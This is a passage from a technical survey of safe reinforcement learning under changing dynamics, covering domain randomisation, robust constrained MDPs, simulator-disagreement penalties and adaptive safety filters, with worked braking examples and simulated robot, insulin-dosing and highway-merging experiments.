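Other proofs concern the policy itself rather than a safety filter. An engineer who trains a policy entirely in simulation wants to know, before the first real run, whether its expected cost will stay within the budget.

### A budget that holds on average

Domain randomisation trains one policy on many simulators, whose parameters come from a probability distribution that the engineer chooses. For a CMDP, the training problem becomes

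maximise E_ξ[ J_ξ(π) ] subject to E_ξ[ C_ξ(π) ] ≤ d

Here ξ stands for the parameters of one simulator, J_ξ(π) and C_ξ(π) are the expected return and cost of the policy π in that simulator, and E_ξ is the average over simulators.

Suppose an engineer trains a policy on two equally likely simulators, one with a dry road and one with a wet road, and the cost is 1 for an episode with a collision and 0 otherwise. A policy that never crashes on the dry road but crashes in 18% of episodes on the wet one has an average cost of 0.09. This meets a budget of 0.1, so training may well produce that policy. If the real road is wet, the cost is 0.18, nearly twice the budget. The average would be accurate for a large fleet spread evenly over both kinds of road, but the engineer is deploying a single vehicle on one of them.

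Because costs cannot be negative, bounding the average cost also weakly limits how many simulators can have high costs. With a budget of 0.1, at most half of the simulators can have a cost of 0.2 or more, and a collision can be certain in at most a tenth. This limit applies to the real system only if that system resembles a random draw from the same distribution as the simulators.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that domain randomisation can fail even if every simulator is close to reality. In its example, the policy chooses once between a bold and a careful action, and the system then stays forever in one of two states. One state gives both reward and cost at every step, and the other gives neither. Suppose the bold action leads to the costly state with probability 0.6 in every simulator and the careful action with probability 0.5, while the real probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6.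 If the budget allows a probability of 0.6, training picks the bold action, which meets the budget exactly in every simulator but exceeds it in reality. The simulators are identical and share the same error, so averaging across them does not cause the failure.

### A budget that holds for the worst dynamics

A *robust CMDP* replaces both averages with worst cases:

maximise min J_p(π) subject to max C_p(π) ≤ d

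The minimum and maximum are taken over all dynamics p in an *uncertainty set*, which contains all the dynamics the engineer considers possible. If the real dynamics belong to the set, the policy is guaranteed to be safe, because the real cost cannot exceed the maximum, which is within the budget. The policy from the two-road example fails this test because its worst-case cost of 0.18 is over the budget. The guarantee depends on choosing the right set, just as a barrier filter's guarantee depends on choosing the right fixed margin.

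Most algorithms require the set of dynamics to be *rectangular*, which means that the worst dynamics in one state do not constrain the worst dynamics in another. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that this is, in a precise sense, the weakest assumption under which dynamic programming, the usual way of working backwards from later states to earlier ones, can find optimal policies. For the vehicle, a rectangular set allows friction of 0.4 at 10 m/s, 0.8 at 9 m/s and 0.4 again at 8 m/s. Friction rarely changes like that on real roads, so the resulting policy may be more cautious than necessary.

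The extra caution helps when the dynamics shift. For a fixed policy, choosing the worst dynamics separately in each state is itself a Markov decision problem, so choices that depend only on the state can raise the cost as much as choices that also vary over time. The worst-case cost is therefore still an upper bound when the dynamics change mid-episode, as long as they stay within the set.

### Why the robust problem is hard to solve

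Algorithms for ordinary CMDPs often use a *Lagrangian*, which subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjusts the multiplier until the policy meets the budget. This works because the combination is just another reward for the same system. In a robust CMDP, the worst dynamics for the return and for the cost can differ. Suppose a vehicle may have to drive uphill or downhill. An uphill road slows it and lowers the return, while a downhill road lengthens the stopping distance and raises the cost. The robust Lagrangian combines the uphill return with the downhill cost, although no single road produces both.

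In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) construct a system with two states and two actions in which the Lagrangian problem and the original problem have different optimal values. A Lagrangian method may therefore miss the best safe policy, although they note that it could still succeed in some cases. Their algorithm uses no Lagrange multiplier, and they prove that it converges to an approximately optimal safe policy under certain regularity conditions. If the uncertainty set is also small enough, it converges at the best known rate.

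Training can also get stuck. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, give an example with two possible dynamics. The change to the policy that would improve the objective under one of them cancels the change that would improve the constraint under the other, so training stops at a poor policy. They avoid adding the two by rewriting the problem in *epigraph form*:

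find the smallest y for which min over π of max{ f(π) − y, h(π) } ≤ 0

Here f is the worst-case objective, written as a quantity to minimise, and h is the amount by which the worst-case cost exceeds the budget. For a given target y, each training update reduces the larger of the two terms. If some policy brings both terms to zero or below, the algorithm lowers y; otherwise it raises y.

The paper originally claimed that this algorithm always finds a nearly optimal policy, but an erratum now states that the main result is incorrect. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, explain why using an example with three states, two possible dynamics and no constraint. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1, but every small change to the first policy raises its worst-case cost, so training that starts there and moves in small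 steps stays there. They also prove that deciding whether any policy satisfies all the constraints of a robust CMDP is NP-hard, even for a rectangular set, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

This does limited damage to safety, because the difficulty lies in finding a policy rather than checking one. If the set is a finite list of small simulators, the engineer can compute the finished policy's cost in each and reject it if any cost exceeds the budget. A policy that passes is safe for all the dynamics on the list, however the engineer found it. But if the search fails, the engineer can't conclude that no safe policy exists. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) derives several convergence rates for an algorithm that trains the policy on the Lagrangian against adversarially chosen dynamics,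 but fast convergence on the Lagrangian does not close the gap that Ma and colleagues found.

### Giving bad cases more weight

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) presents RAMU, a method that lies between the average and the worst case and needs only one simulator. For each recorded step, RAMU generates several alternative next states, estimates the future cost from each, and takes a weighted average in which the highest costs count most. The main experiments use five alternatives, each of which stretches or shrinks the recorded change in every state variable by up to 20%. The weights, from the highest cost to the lowest, are about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%, whereas a plain average would use 20% each.

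In the two-road example, applying the same rule to the total costs gives the wet road a weight of 77%. The weighted cost is 0.14, so the policy fails. But a policy that crashes in 12% of episodes on the wet road has a weighted cost of 0.093 and passes, even though its cost on that road is above the budget.

Queeney and Benosman prove that RAMU's constraint is equivalent to keeping the average cost within budget for the worst distribution in a certain set, where every distribution is a reweighting of the one the designer chose. The guarantee therefore covers cases where bad dynamics are more likely than the designer assumed, but not dynamics the designer left out. If the designer allows changes of up to 20%, a braking vehicle always loses at least 80% as much speed per step as on the dry road. Under full braking on the wet road, it loses only half as much, so the guarantee does not cover a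 halving of friction.

In tests on five simulated robot tasks whose physical parameters were varied after training, RAMU's policies met the safety constraint in 80% of cases, compared with 51% for the same learning algorithm without RAMU. Domain randomisation reached 76% when training varied the parameter that changed in the tests, but only 55% when training varied a different one. Most of domain randomisation's benefit therefore depended on the designer anticipating which parameter would change.

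### How far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost

The method of As and colleagues keeps domain randomisation but corrects for how much it may underestimate the real cost. To derive the correction, they consider a hypothetical run in which one policy acts in one simulator for the first k steps and on the real system afterwards. The run is entirely real at k = 0 and becomes entirely simulated as k grows. Raising k by one replaces the real dynamics with simulated dynamics for a single step, so the difference between the real and simulated costs is a sum of one-step differences.

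Each one-step difference depends on two quantities. One is the distance D(s,a) between the simulated and real next states after action a in state s. If chance plays a part, this is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the simulated outcomes to match the real ones. The other is L, the fastest rate at which the expected future cost can change with the state. If the next state is wrong by D, the future cost is wrong by at most L × D. Adding up the steps with their discount factors gives

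real cost ≤ simulated cost + γ/(1 − γ) × L × average D

The simulated cost is an average over simulators. The average distance is taken over both the simulators and the states and actions that the policy visits in them, with earlier steps weighted more heavily.

This bound can be strict. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the probability of a collision rises by at most 10 percentage points for each metre of error in position, so L is 0.1 per metre. An average error of 1 mm per step then adds 0.0099 to the bound. If a policy has a simulated cost of 0.09 and a budget of 0.1, that is nearly all of the remaining 0.01.

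The bound suggests charging the policy for visiting states where the simulator is wrong:

penalised cost = c(s,a) + γ × L × (largest D(s,a) of any simulator)

SPiDR's safety theorem guarantees that if a policy's expected penalised cost is within the budget in simulation, its ordinary cost is within the budget on the real system. This holds because the penalty is at least as large as the correction in the bound. The paper's formula divides the penalty by another factor of 1 − γ, which makes the policy more cautious but does not change the conclusion.

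The theorem assumes that some policy can meet the penalised budget. If none can, the only remedies As and colleagues see are a better simulator or careful learning on the real system. The theorem also assumes that L is finite. When the dynamics have no randomness, a vehicle that stops 1 cm short of the wall incurs a cost of 0 and one that hits it incurs a cost of 1, so the cost jumps and no finite L exists. Making the cost grow with the energy of the impact, as they do for a race car, avoids the jump. The penalty is the hardest requirement to meet, because calculating D requires knowing the real dynamics.

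### Disagreement as a stand-in for error

SPiDR therefore estimates the penalty from the simulators alone. At each step of a training run, it copies the current state and action into n further simulators with different parameters and advances each by one step. It calculates the variance of the n predictions for each state variable and sums these variances. It then adds λ times this sum to the cost of the step, where λ is a weight the engineer chooses. The rest of domain randomisation stays the same, and any CMDP algorithm can do the training.

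Suppose a road's friction is unknown, and one simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.4 while another uses 0.8. If the vehicle brakes gently at 2 m/s², both simulators predict the same speed and the policy receives no penalty. If it brakes fully from 10 m/s, they predict speeds of 9.6 and 9.2 m/s after a tenth of a second, so the policy receives a penalty. Training therefore favours braking early and gently, which is sensible when the friction is unknown.

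But disagreement between the simulators reflects only the uncertainty that the designer put into them. Suppose instead that the engineer has measured friction well, so the simulators use 0.79 and 0.81, but the real brakes respond 0.2 s late and no simulator includes the delay. The table compares the two cases after 0.1 s of full braking from 10 m/s.

| Simulators | Real vehicle | Predicted speeds | Real speed | Variance of predictions | Largest error |
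|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction 0.4 and 0.8 | Friction 0.4, no delay | 9.61 and 9.22 m/s | 9.61 m/s | 0.04 | 0.39 m/s |
| Friction 0.79 and 0.81 | Friction 0.8, delay of 0.2 s | 9.23 and 9.21 m/s | 10.00 m/s | 0.0001 | 0.79 m/s |

With the delay, the error is twice as large but the variance is about 400 times smaller. A policy that brakes fully from 7 m stops about half a metre short of the wall in both simulators and incurs almost no penalty, but the real vehicle hits the wall at 4.6 m/s.

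The problem remains even when the system is random. In the example of the bold and careful actions, the simulators are identical, so their predictions vary only by chance. The variance is 0.24 for the bold action and 0.25 for the careful one, so the only safe action gets the slightly larger penalty.

### What the engineer has to know

As and colleagues address this gap with a second theorem. It states that with high probability,

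largest D(s,a) ≤ C₁ × variance + C₂ × ε + terms that shrink as n grows

The number ε limits how far the real dynamics, and those of each simulator, may be from the mixture of all the simulators, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is infinite if the real system can reach states that the simulators rule out, as the delayed vehicle does. Even with random disturbances of about 0.1 m/s in every speed, the delay corresponds to an ε of about 31. Once ε is above 0.75, the ε term in the proof exceeds the largest possible distance between two states, so the bound excludes nothing. The theorem therefore covers the delay only by assuming that the delay is small.

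It also requires the predictions to vary by some minimum amount in every state, because C₁ grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. The friction simulators violate this condition under gentle braking, where they all predict the same speed. As and colleagues consider the condition mild because real systems are noisy, but the variance comes from the simulators, so they must include noise too.

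Another difficulty is that the terms that shrink with the number of simulators, n, grow with the number of distinct states. For a system with only 1,000 states, these terms exceed the largest possible distance unless n is in the tens of thousands, whereas eight simulators were enough in SPiDR's own simulation tests. So the theorem gives a reason to expect disagreement to track error, as the paper presents it, but does not certify the penalty used in practice.

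In the first row of the table, multiplying the variance by a weight λ of about 10 gives an adequate estimate of the error in speed. The delayed brakes would need a λ of about 8,000, and at that weight ordinary uncertainty about friction would push the penalized cost of almost any hard braking over the budget. The paper recommends starting with values of λ for which the penalty is about as large as the ordinary cost, trying the largest on the real system, and then lowering λ until the cost measured there approaches the budget. The first real run is safe only if that largest value is large enough, which the engineer must judge from prior knowledge of the simulator's accuracy.

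An engineer who suspects a delay can add one of random length to the simulators. With delays of 0 and 0.2 s, the variance at the start of braking rises to 0.15, which the penalty can measure. Without that suspicion, the engineer could still train with a smaller budget, which adds a margin even where the simulators agree but also restricts the policy where they are accurate. The margin may not be enough. In a race car experiment by As and colleagues with a budget of zero, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met it.

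### One cautious policy or an adaptive one

Caution has a price in return, and Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, derive a limit on it. Suppose an estimate f(π) never exceeds the real return V(π) of any policy and falls short of it by at most ζ. The engineer deploys the policy π_f with the highest estimate, while π* is the policy with the highest real return. Then

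V(π_f) ≥ f(π_f) ≥ f(π*) ≥ V(π*) − ζ

The deployed policy's return is at least as high as its estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the estimate for π*, which is at most ζ below π*'s true return. If the best possible return is 100 and ζ is 15, the deployed policy's return is at least 85.

Zhang and colleagues construct such an estimate from the worst-case return over an uncertainty set around each simulator. This requires an upper bound on the distance between the simulators and the real system, which may come from experts or from a little real data. Without either, the engineer can use the largest distance that is mathematically possible, but the resulting policy will be very cautious. Each simulator gives a lower bound on the real return, and the highest of these bounds is still valid, so a poor simulator among several good ones need not make the estimate worse. Plain domain randomisation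 lacks this protection because it averages over all the simulators, including the poor one.

The result concerns only return, with no cost budget. SPiDR's theorem addresses safety but does not bound how much the penalty reduces return.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that data from the real system can shrink the uncertainty set and so reduce ζ. An adaptive policy gathers such data as it runs. Suppose a road is either dry or wet for a whole drive, and a wall may come into view 9 m ahead at any time. A single cautious policy must keep to 8.4 m/s and takes 119 seconds to cover a kilometre. A policy that first tests the brakes can drive at 11.9 m/s if the road is dry and finish in 84 seconds, plus a second or two for the test. The test gains nothing on a wet road. If the road can turn wet without warning, the adaptive policy must also keep to 8.4 m/s.

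Inference therefore helps when the parameter stays constant for longer than it takes to identify and the policy can identify it from a safe distance. A policy that responds only to the present state cannot benefit from inference. As and colleagues note that, in general, the best policy under domain randomisation depends on the history of observations. They prove their results for policies without memory and state that the results extend directly to policies with memory.

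One way to make the extension is to count the policy's memory as part of the state, but this can weaken the bound because L then also measures how strongly the future cost depends on that memory. Suppose the policy drives at 11.9 m/s if its friction estimate is above 0.6 and at 8.4 m/s otherwise. An error of 0.02 in the estimate can then determine whether the vehicle can stop, so L is large and even a small gap between simulator and reality requires a large penalty. A policy that changes its speed gradually with the estimate has a smaller L, but loses some of the time the test would have saved.

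## Simulation experiments with controllers that infer the change

Where proofs about adaptive policies are loose or missing, the evidence comes from simulation experiments. Most of the controllers in this section keep their weights fixed after training and infer from recent observations how the system now behaves. Research combining this kind of inference with safety limits goes back at least to 2021, when Chen, Liu and colleagues presented *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*. In the four more recent experiments below, a safety filter also checks the policy's actions. Unlike the other three methods, LILAC+ reads the current conditions from the simulator and lets the policy keep learning while it runs.

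### Fitting a model to recent transitions

Kwon and colleagues call their method Adaptive Shielding, and the weighted sum of basis functions that predicts the next state a *function encoder*:

predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a)

The neural networks g₁ to gₖ were trained on 1,000 simulated episodes with varied physical parameters and then frozen. Fitting the coefficients b₁ to bₖ to the recorded transitions is a least-squares problem with only k unknowns, so it stays fast even when the record is long. The experiment on a simulated running robot with 14 hidden parameters used five coefficients.

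Suppose two basis functions describe a braking vehicle. One gives its deceleration on a dry road (friction 0.8) and the other its deceleration on ice (0.1), but the road is wet (0.4). Very gentle braking slows the vehicle equally on all three surfaces, so the two coefficients must add up to 1. Full braking gives 3.9 m/s² on the wet road, where the dry-road function gives 7.8 and the ice function 1.0. The coefficients that fit both observations are 3/7 for the dry road and 4/7 for ice. The encoder then predicts the deceleration under full braking on the wet road exactly, although it has no basis function for wet roads.

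The example also has two weaknesses. If the vehicle has never braked harder than 3 m/s² on the wet road, the best fit is a coefficient of 1 for the dry road, because both roads deliver that much braking in full. Once the encoder has coefficients of 3/7 and 4/7, it predicts a deceleration of only 1.8 m/s² when the driver asks for 3 m/s², which the wet road would deliver. More basis functions would reduce the second error but not the first.

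In tests with parameters outside the training range, the function encoder predicted next states about as accurately as two networks that received the true parameters as input. A transformer, which reads the record as a sequence, was less reliable.

### Turning past errors into a margin

The filter also needs to know how far to trust these predictions. *Conformal prediction* answers this from the record of past errors. The controller notes by how much each prediction missed, sorts the misses by size, and takes one near the top of the list as its margin Γ. With t past errors and an allowed failure probability δ, the margin is the error at position

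(t + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

counting from the smallest. With 100 past errors and δ at 0.02, that is the 99th, or the second largest. If the order of the errors carries no information, the next error exceeds this margin with a probability of at most 2%. The method needs no assumption about the predictor or the shape of the noise. Unlike the error bars of the Gaussian process in RL-CBF, the margin also grows when predictions start to go wrong.

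A robot's errors have an order, since each depends on where the robot has just been. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version that keeps adjusting the margin to hold the share of misses near 2% over time, though the misses can still cluster. If predictions have been accurate for 500 steps when the road turns wet, the basic rule uses the tenth-largest error, so ten bad predictions must accumulate before the margin covers them. At ten predictions per second this takes a second, but the vehicle that met the wet road 14 m from the wall had an eighth of a second. The adaptive version may react sooner, depending on its settings.

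The experiments do not include this case, because the parameters change only between episodes. The transient therefore occurs at the start of each episode, when the model is least reliable because its coefficients are estimated from few transitions. The robot also has the least protection then, because the filter runs without the conformal margin for the first 100 steps while the controller collects errors.

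### Scoring the candidate actions

The filter starts work only when the robot comes close to danger, which in the experiments means within 0.275 distance units of it. It then draws several candidate actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each, and computes

score = predicted clearance − 2Γ

The clearance is how far the distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds the required minimum. Each action's score is its predicted clearance minus twice the margin Γ, because the predictions of the robot's and the obstacle's positions may both be wrong. If Γ is 3 cm and the predicted clearances of three actions are 10, 7 and 4 cm, their scores are 4, 1 and −2. The filter discards the third action and chooses at random among the best of the others. If no score is positive, it takes the action with the highest score.

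The filter typically predicts only one or two steps ahead because errors compound over longer forecasts. With steps of 0.1 s, it would flag a vehicle approaching a wall at 10 m/s only when the wall is a metre or two away, but the vehicle needs 6.4 m to stop even on a dry road. Unlike a barrier function, the filter's score does not account for stopping distance. The filter therefore suits robots that can stop or turn almost at once, and for anything heavier the policy itself has to avoid dangerous situations. To encourage this, Kwon and colleagues add a term to the training objective that lowers the value of actions with high predicted future costs.

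Their theorem concerns the average cost rate, which is the long-run share of time steps with a violation. It has two parts. When some action passes the test, a violation requires a prediction error larger than the margin, which has a probability of at most δ. When no action passes, the theorem assumes the worst, a certain violation. If ε is the average probability that no action passes, then

average cost rate ≤ δ(1 − ε) + ε = δ + ε(1 − δ)

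With δ at 0.02 and ε at 0.05, the bound is 0.069, or violations in 6.9% of steps. The robots violated the limits less often than that without a filter. In training, policies from RCPO, the algorithm the method builds on, did so in 0.6% to 2.5% of steps. With the same δ, the bound falls below 2.5% only if ε is below about 0.005.

If the filter rejects every action half the time, the bound is 51%, and if it always rejects every action, the bound is 100%, which holds for any controller. A shift in the dynamics also tends to raise ε. When predictions get worse, the margin widens and fewer actions pass, and slippery ground also reduces the number of safe actions. The bound is therefore loosest in the conditions the filter is meant to handle. It is also a limit over infinitely many steps, so a transient of finite length does not affect it.

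### Robots with altered physics

Kwon and colleagues tested the method in Safety-Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazards. They used two robots, Point and Car, and four tasks: driving to a goal, pressing buttons, pushing an object, and circling inside a boundary. At the start of each training episode, they multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. In the held-out tests, the factors came from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5. The exception was damping in the circling task, which they only raised, because low damping made the simulator unstable. They trained each method with three seeds and ran each finished policy for 100 test episodes.

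The six baselines were standard safe learning algorithms (Saute, PPO-Lag, RCPO, CPO, CUP and USL), all of which received the true parameters as an input. Adaptive Shielding had to infer them, so the comparison favours the baselines. Even with that information, the baselines did worse on the Point robot when the parameters varied between episodes than when they stayed fixed. Their combined return fell from 25.9 to 16.5, and their combined cost rose from 18.0 to 38.4.

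On the held-out shifts, the full method had high return and a low cost rate on all the tasks. CPO and Saute also kept costs low but had lower returns, and the results of the other baselines varied widely. Kwon and colleagues plot these results but don't tabulate them, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. They also added two hazards to the layout in three of the four tasks, so those tests change the layout as well as the physics.

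Kwon and colleagues' tables of training results are less uniform than their plots. They ran the full method on top of RCPO with 5, 10, 20 and 50 candidate actions for each robot and task. It had a lower cost rate than RCPO alone in 19 of the 32 combinations. With 50 candidates the rate was lower in seven of eight cases, but with 20 it was lower in only two. They see no consistent pattern and attribute this to large prediction errors, which can give an unsafe action a good score. The gain was clearest where the original policy was worst. When the Point robot circled, the full method reduced PPO-Lag's cost rate from 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%.

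The filter triggered in 7% to 29% of steps, most often in the button task. Episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute than with RCPO alone; for the Car pushing an object, the time rose from 4.7 to 6.5 s. The trigger rate measures how often the robot came close enough for the filter to start checking. It does not measure how often every candidate failed, which is the ε that the theorem depends on.

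Kwon and colleagues say the main risk of their method is false confidence. Users may trust the probabilistic guarantee when its assumptions do not hold, or when the function encoder's training data barely cover extreme dynamics, and the filter may fail in these cases. Kwon and colleagues recommend using the filter as one of several safety layers, testing it under harder shifts and rare events, and reporting its trigger rates and failures.

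### Patients the policy has never met

A patient's response to insulin depends on many properties that no sensor measures, whereas a robot's friction is one number that an experimenter can look up. A doctor also cannot let a policy learn by trial and error on each new patient. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) designed a test for this problem in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulator follows the UVA–Padova family of models, which describe digestion, insulin and blood glucose with differential equations. Every five minutes, the policy receives a glucose reading and the recent history of meals and insulin, and may recommend an insulin dose or a snack.

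They trained eight safe learning algorithms, each on a single virtual patient per group. The nine groups combined three age groups with three kinds of treatment: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without. They then tested each policy for seven simulated days on the nine other patients in its group. The main measure is time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A risk index also penalises dangerous values, low ones more heavily. The targets were a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5.

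| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
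| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |

PCPO never learned the task. The other seven algorithms met both targets on the training patient but neither on the unseen patients. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, or two to three hours a day, from 83–89% on the training patient to 74–78% on the unseen ones. Their ranking on the training patient is therefore of little use for predicting how they will perform on new patients.

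The experiment's design partly explains the size of the gap. The policies trained on only one patient, so they could not learn how patients differ, and some of the nine others may be harder to treat. Separating these two effects would require training a policy on each test patient and measuring how well it does. The result still shows that a policy that meets a safety limit in training does not necessarily meet it under new dynamics.

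### What filtering restored

Kwon and colleagues then added a filter without retraining the policies. Its predictor resembles a function encoder, except that each basis function produces a whole glucose curve up to two hours ahead. The predictor fits the weights to the patient's recent data. In the simulator, its average error over those two hours was 2.8 mg/dL.

The filter has three modes. Below 60 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and orders carbohydrates regardless of the prediction. At 80 or above, it forecasts the effect of the policy's most likely actions and penalises those that would take glucose below 80 or too close to the upper limit. Between 60 and 80, the forecasting check is off because small amounts of noise in that range made the filter order snacks repeatedly.

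The table shows the results with the filter, with the change from the unfiltered policy in brackets.

| Algorithm | Type 1: time in range | Type 1: risk | Type 2, pump: time in range | Type 2, pump: risk | Type 2, no pump: time in range | Type 2, no pump: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 85.5% (+4.7) | 3.4 (−1.5) | 95.1% (+13.5) | 2.1 (−2.8) | 80.0% (+5.2) | 5.2 (−1.2) |
| CUP | 73.3% (−0.2) | 7.1 (0.0) | 80.2% (+4.2) | 5.3 (−0.9) | 84.5% (+3.7) | 4.5 (−0.7) |
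| FOCOPS | 82.6% (+3.1) | 4.5 (−1.0) | 76.7% (+3.5) | 5.9 (−0.9) | 79.7% (+5.4) | 5.1 (−1.4) |
| CRPO | 83.8% (+7.8) | 3.9 (−2.2) | 86.5% (+8.0) | 4.3 (−1.0) | 85.6% (+11.8) | 3.5 (−2.5) |
| PCPO | 35.1% (−0.1) | 21.3 (+0.2) | 43.6% (+2.0) | 17.8 (−0.7) | 45.1% (+2.9) | 17.8 (−1.3) |
| PPO-Lag | 85.6% (+8.1) | 4.0 (−1.8) | 93.0% (+14.2) | 2.7 (−2.4) | 81.8% (+4.5) | 4.9 (−1.1) |
| RCPO | 86.5% (+6.9) | 3.3 (−2.3) | 84.3% (+12.7) | 4.6 (−2.4) | 80.3% (+0.9) | 5.1 (−0.1) |
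| TRPO-Lag | 82.7% (+5.8) | 4.7 (−1.4) | 81.4% (+4.1) | 4.6 (−1.3) | 73.4% (+0.7) | 6.6 (−0.8) |

Without the filter, only CPO met both targets, and only in the two groups with a pump. With the filter, 14 of the 24 combinations met both. The paper's headline gains of 13 to 14 points for PPO-Lag and CPO come from type 2 patients with a pump; in the other two groups, the same algorithms gained 4 to 8 points. Among patients without a pump, the filter also made glucose less steady for PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag, though time in range rose slightly.

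The filter can only choose among actions that the policy is likely to take, so it did little to improve PCPO's poor policies. A simple filter with fixed glucose thresholds sometimes did better with such policies, but with other policies it was often worse than no filter. The simple filter gave so much insulin for high glucose that glucose fell too low, and then gave food that drove it up again.

A theorem supports the 80 mg/dL threshold. If the probability that the forecast overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL is at most α, an action that passes keeps glucose at 70 mg/dL or above throughout the forecast period with probability at least 1 − α. The filter used in the experiments doesn't meet these conditions, because it makes failing actions less likely but doesn't rule them out, and it checks nothing between 60 and 80.

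The simulated patients were also easier to handle than real ones because they always followed a recommendation that the simulator's safety rules allowed. Those rules rejected insulin when glucose was below 70 mg/dL and meals when it was above 200, so even the unfiltered policies had some protection. Kwon and colleagues note that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. In the main text, they describe the predictor's training data by age group but don't say whether it included data from the test patients. If it did, the filter's predictor had already been trained on patients who were new to the policy.

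### A controller that is told what changed

In the experiments described so far, the filter's predictions adapted while the safety limit stayed the same. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, adapts the limit itself. The method, LILAC+, controls a simulated car that has to merge onto a highway. The context consists of traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise, all of which change over time. Three kinds of constraint use a forecast of the next contexts.

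Context-based constraints set the minimum gap to the car in front, the minimum time to collision and similar limits, and tighten them when the forecast predicts dense traffic. Adaptation-speed constraints compare how fast the context will change with how fast the controller can cope:

ρ = speed of change required / speed of change achievable

The denominator comes from experience. It is the largest recent change after which the car returned to normal driving without an emergency action. If ρ is above 1, the limits tighten further. The last kind, soft-to-hard constraints, divides what is left of the cost budget over the remaining steps:

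highest cost allowed now = (B / N) / (1 + w₁R + w₂ max(0, ρ − 1))

B is the remaining budget, N is the number of steps left, R is the predicted risk, and the designer chooses the weights w₁ and w₂. With a remaining budget of 2 and 100 steps left, the allowed cost is 0.02 per step. If the risk term is 1 and the speed term is 0.5, the allowed cost falls to 0.008. This difference matters only if the cost can take intermediate values. If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, both limits forbid the same actions.

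Tomashevskiy compared LILAC+ with the same learning algorithm under fixed constraints and under none, in 30 runs from ten seeds with strongly changing conditions.

| Controller | Violations | Reward | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.1 | 177.6 | 1,857 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.5 | 2,024 |
| Adaptive constraints (LILAC+) | 1.55 | 109.7 | 1,913 |

Most of the improvement came from having constraints at all. Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations and reduced the reward by a third. Adapting them removed two thirds of the remaining violations and reduced the reward by another 8%. The car with fixed constraints kept more clearance overall and still had more violations, which suggests that LILAC+ timed its caution better. But the comparison includes only one fixed setting, and a slightly stricter one might have achieved similar results.

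The larger limitation is that the controller is given the context. Tomashevskiy states that the detector reads the active context from the simulator and adds recent safety events. On a real road, the controller would have to infer from its sensors that drivers have become more aggressive. It might notice late or mistake a few impatient drivers for a general trend, and the noise that forms part of the context would also affect its sensors. The experiment therefore tests whether the constraints suit a known context, but does not measure how many violations would occur while the controller was still identifying the context. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that inaccurate detection could produce the wrong constraints, especially after abrupt or unfamiliar changes, and describes the safety claims as conditional on accurate detection.

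The experimenter could easily model detector errors by delaying the label by one second or replacing it with a wrong one in 10% of steps, and could then count the violations again.

### Checking actions against the remaining budget

*In-context* reinforcement learning gives the policy a record that spans several episodes of the same task, so that the policy's behaviour improves as the record grows. SCARED, an existing method of this kind, trains a policy to respect a given cost budget. A frozen policy may still choose actions likely to exceed the budget, so *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter to SCARED.

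Several networks predict the total cost from now until the end of the episode for each candidate action, and the filter uses the highest prediction. An action's margin is the remaining budget minus this predicted cost. If the margin is negative, the filter multiplies the action's weight by e to the power of the margin. Suppose the remaining budget is 3 and the policy considers two actions equally good, with predicted costs of 2 and 5. The first keeps its full weight. The second has a margin of −2, which reduces its weight to 0.14 of the original, so the filter still picks it about 12% of the time. Kwon and colleagues prefer this soft rule to a strict cut-off because the cost predictions may be wrong.

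They prove a bound on how much of the margin survives a single step:

best margin at the next step ≥ margin of the chosen action − cost prediction error − L × state prediction error

L limits how quickly the predicted cost can change with the state. If the two error terms total 0.5 at every step, they could use up a margin of 2 in four steps. Kwon and colleagues describe the result as conditional, not as a guarantee for the running system, which may still choose actions with a negative margin.

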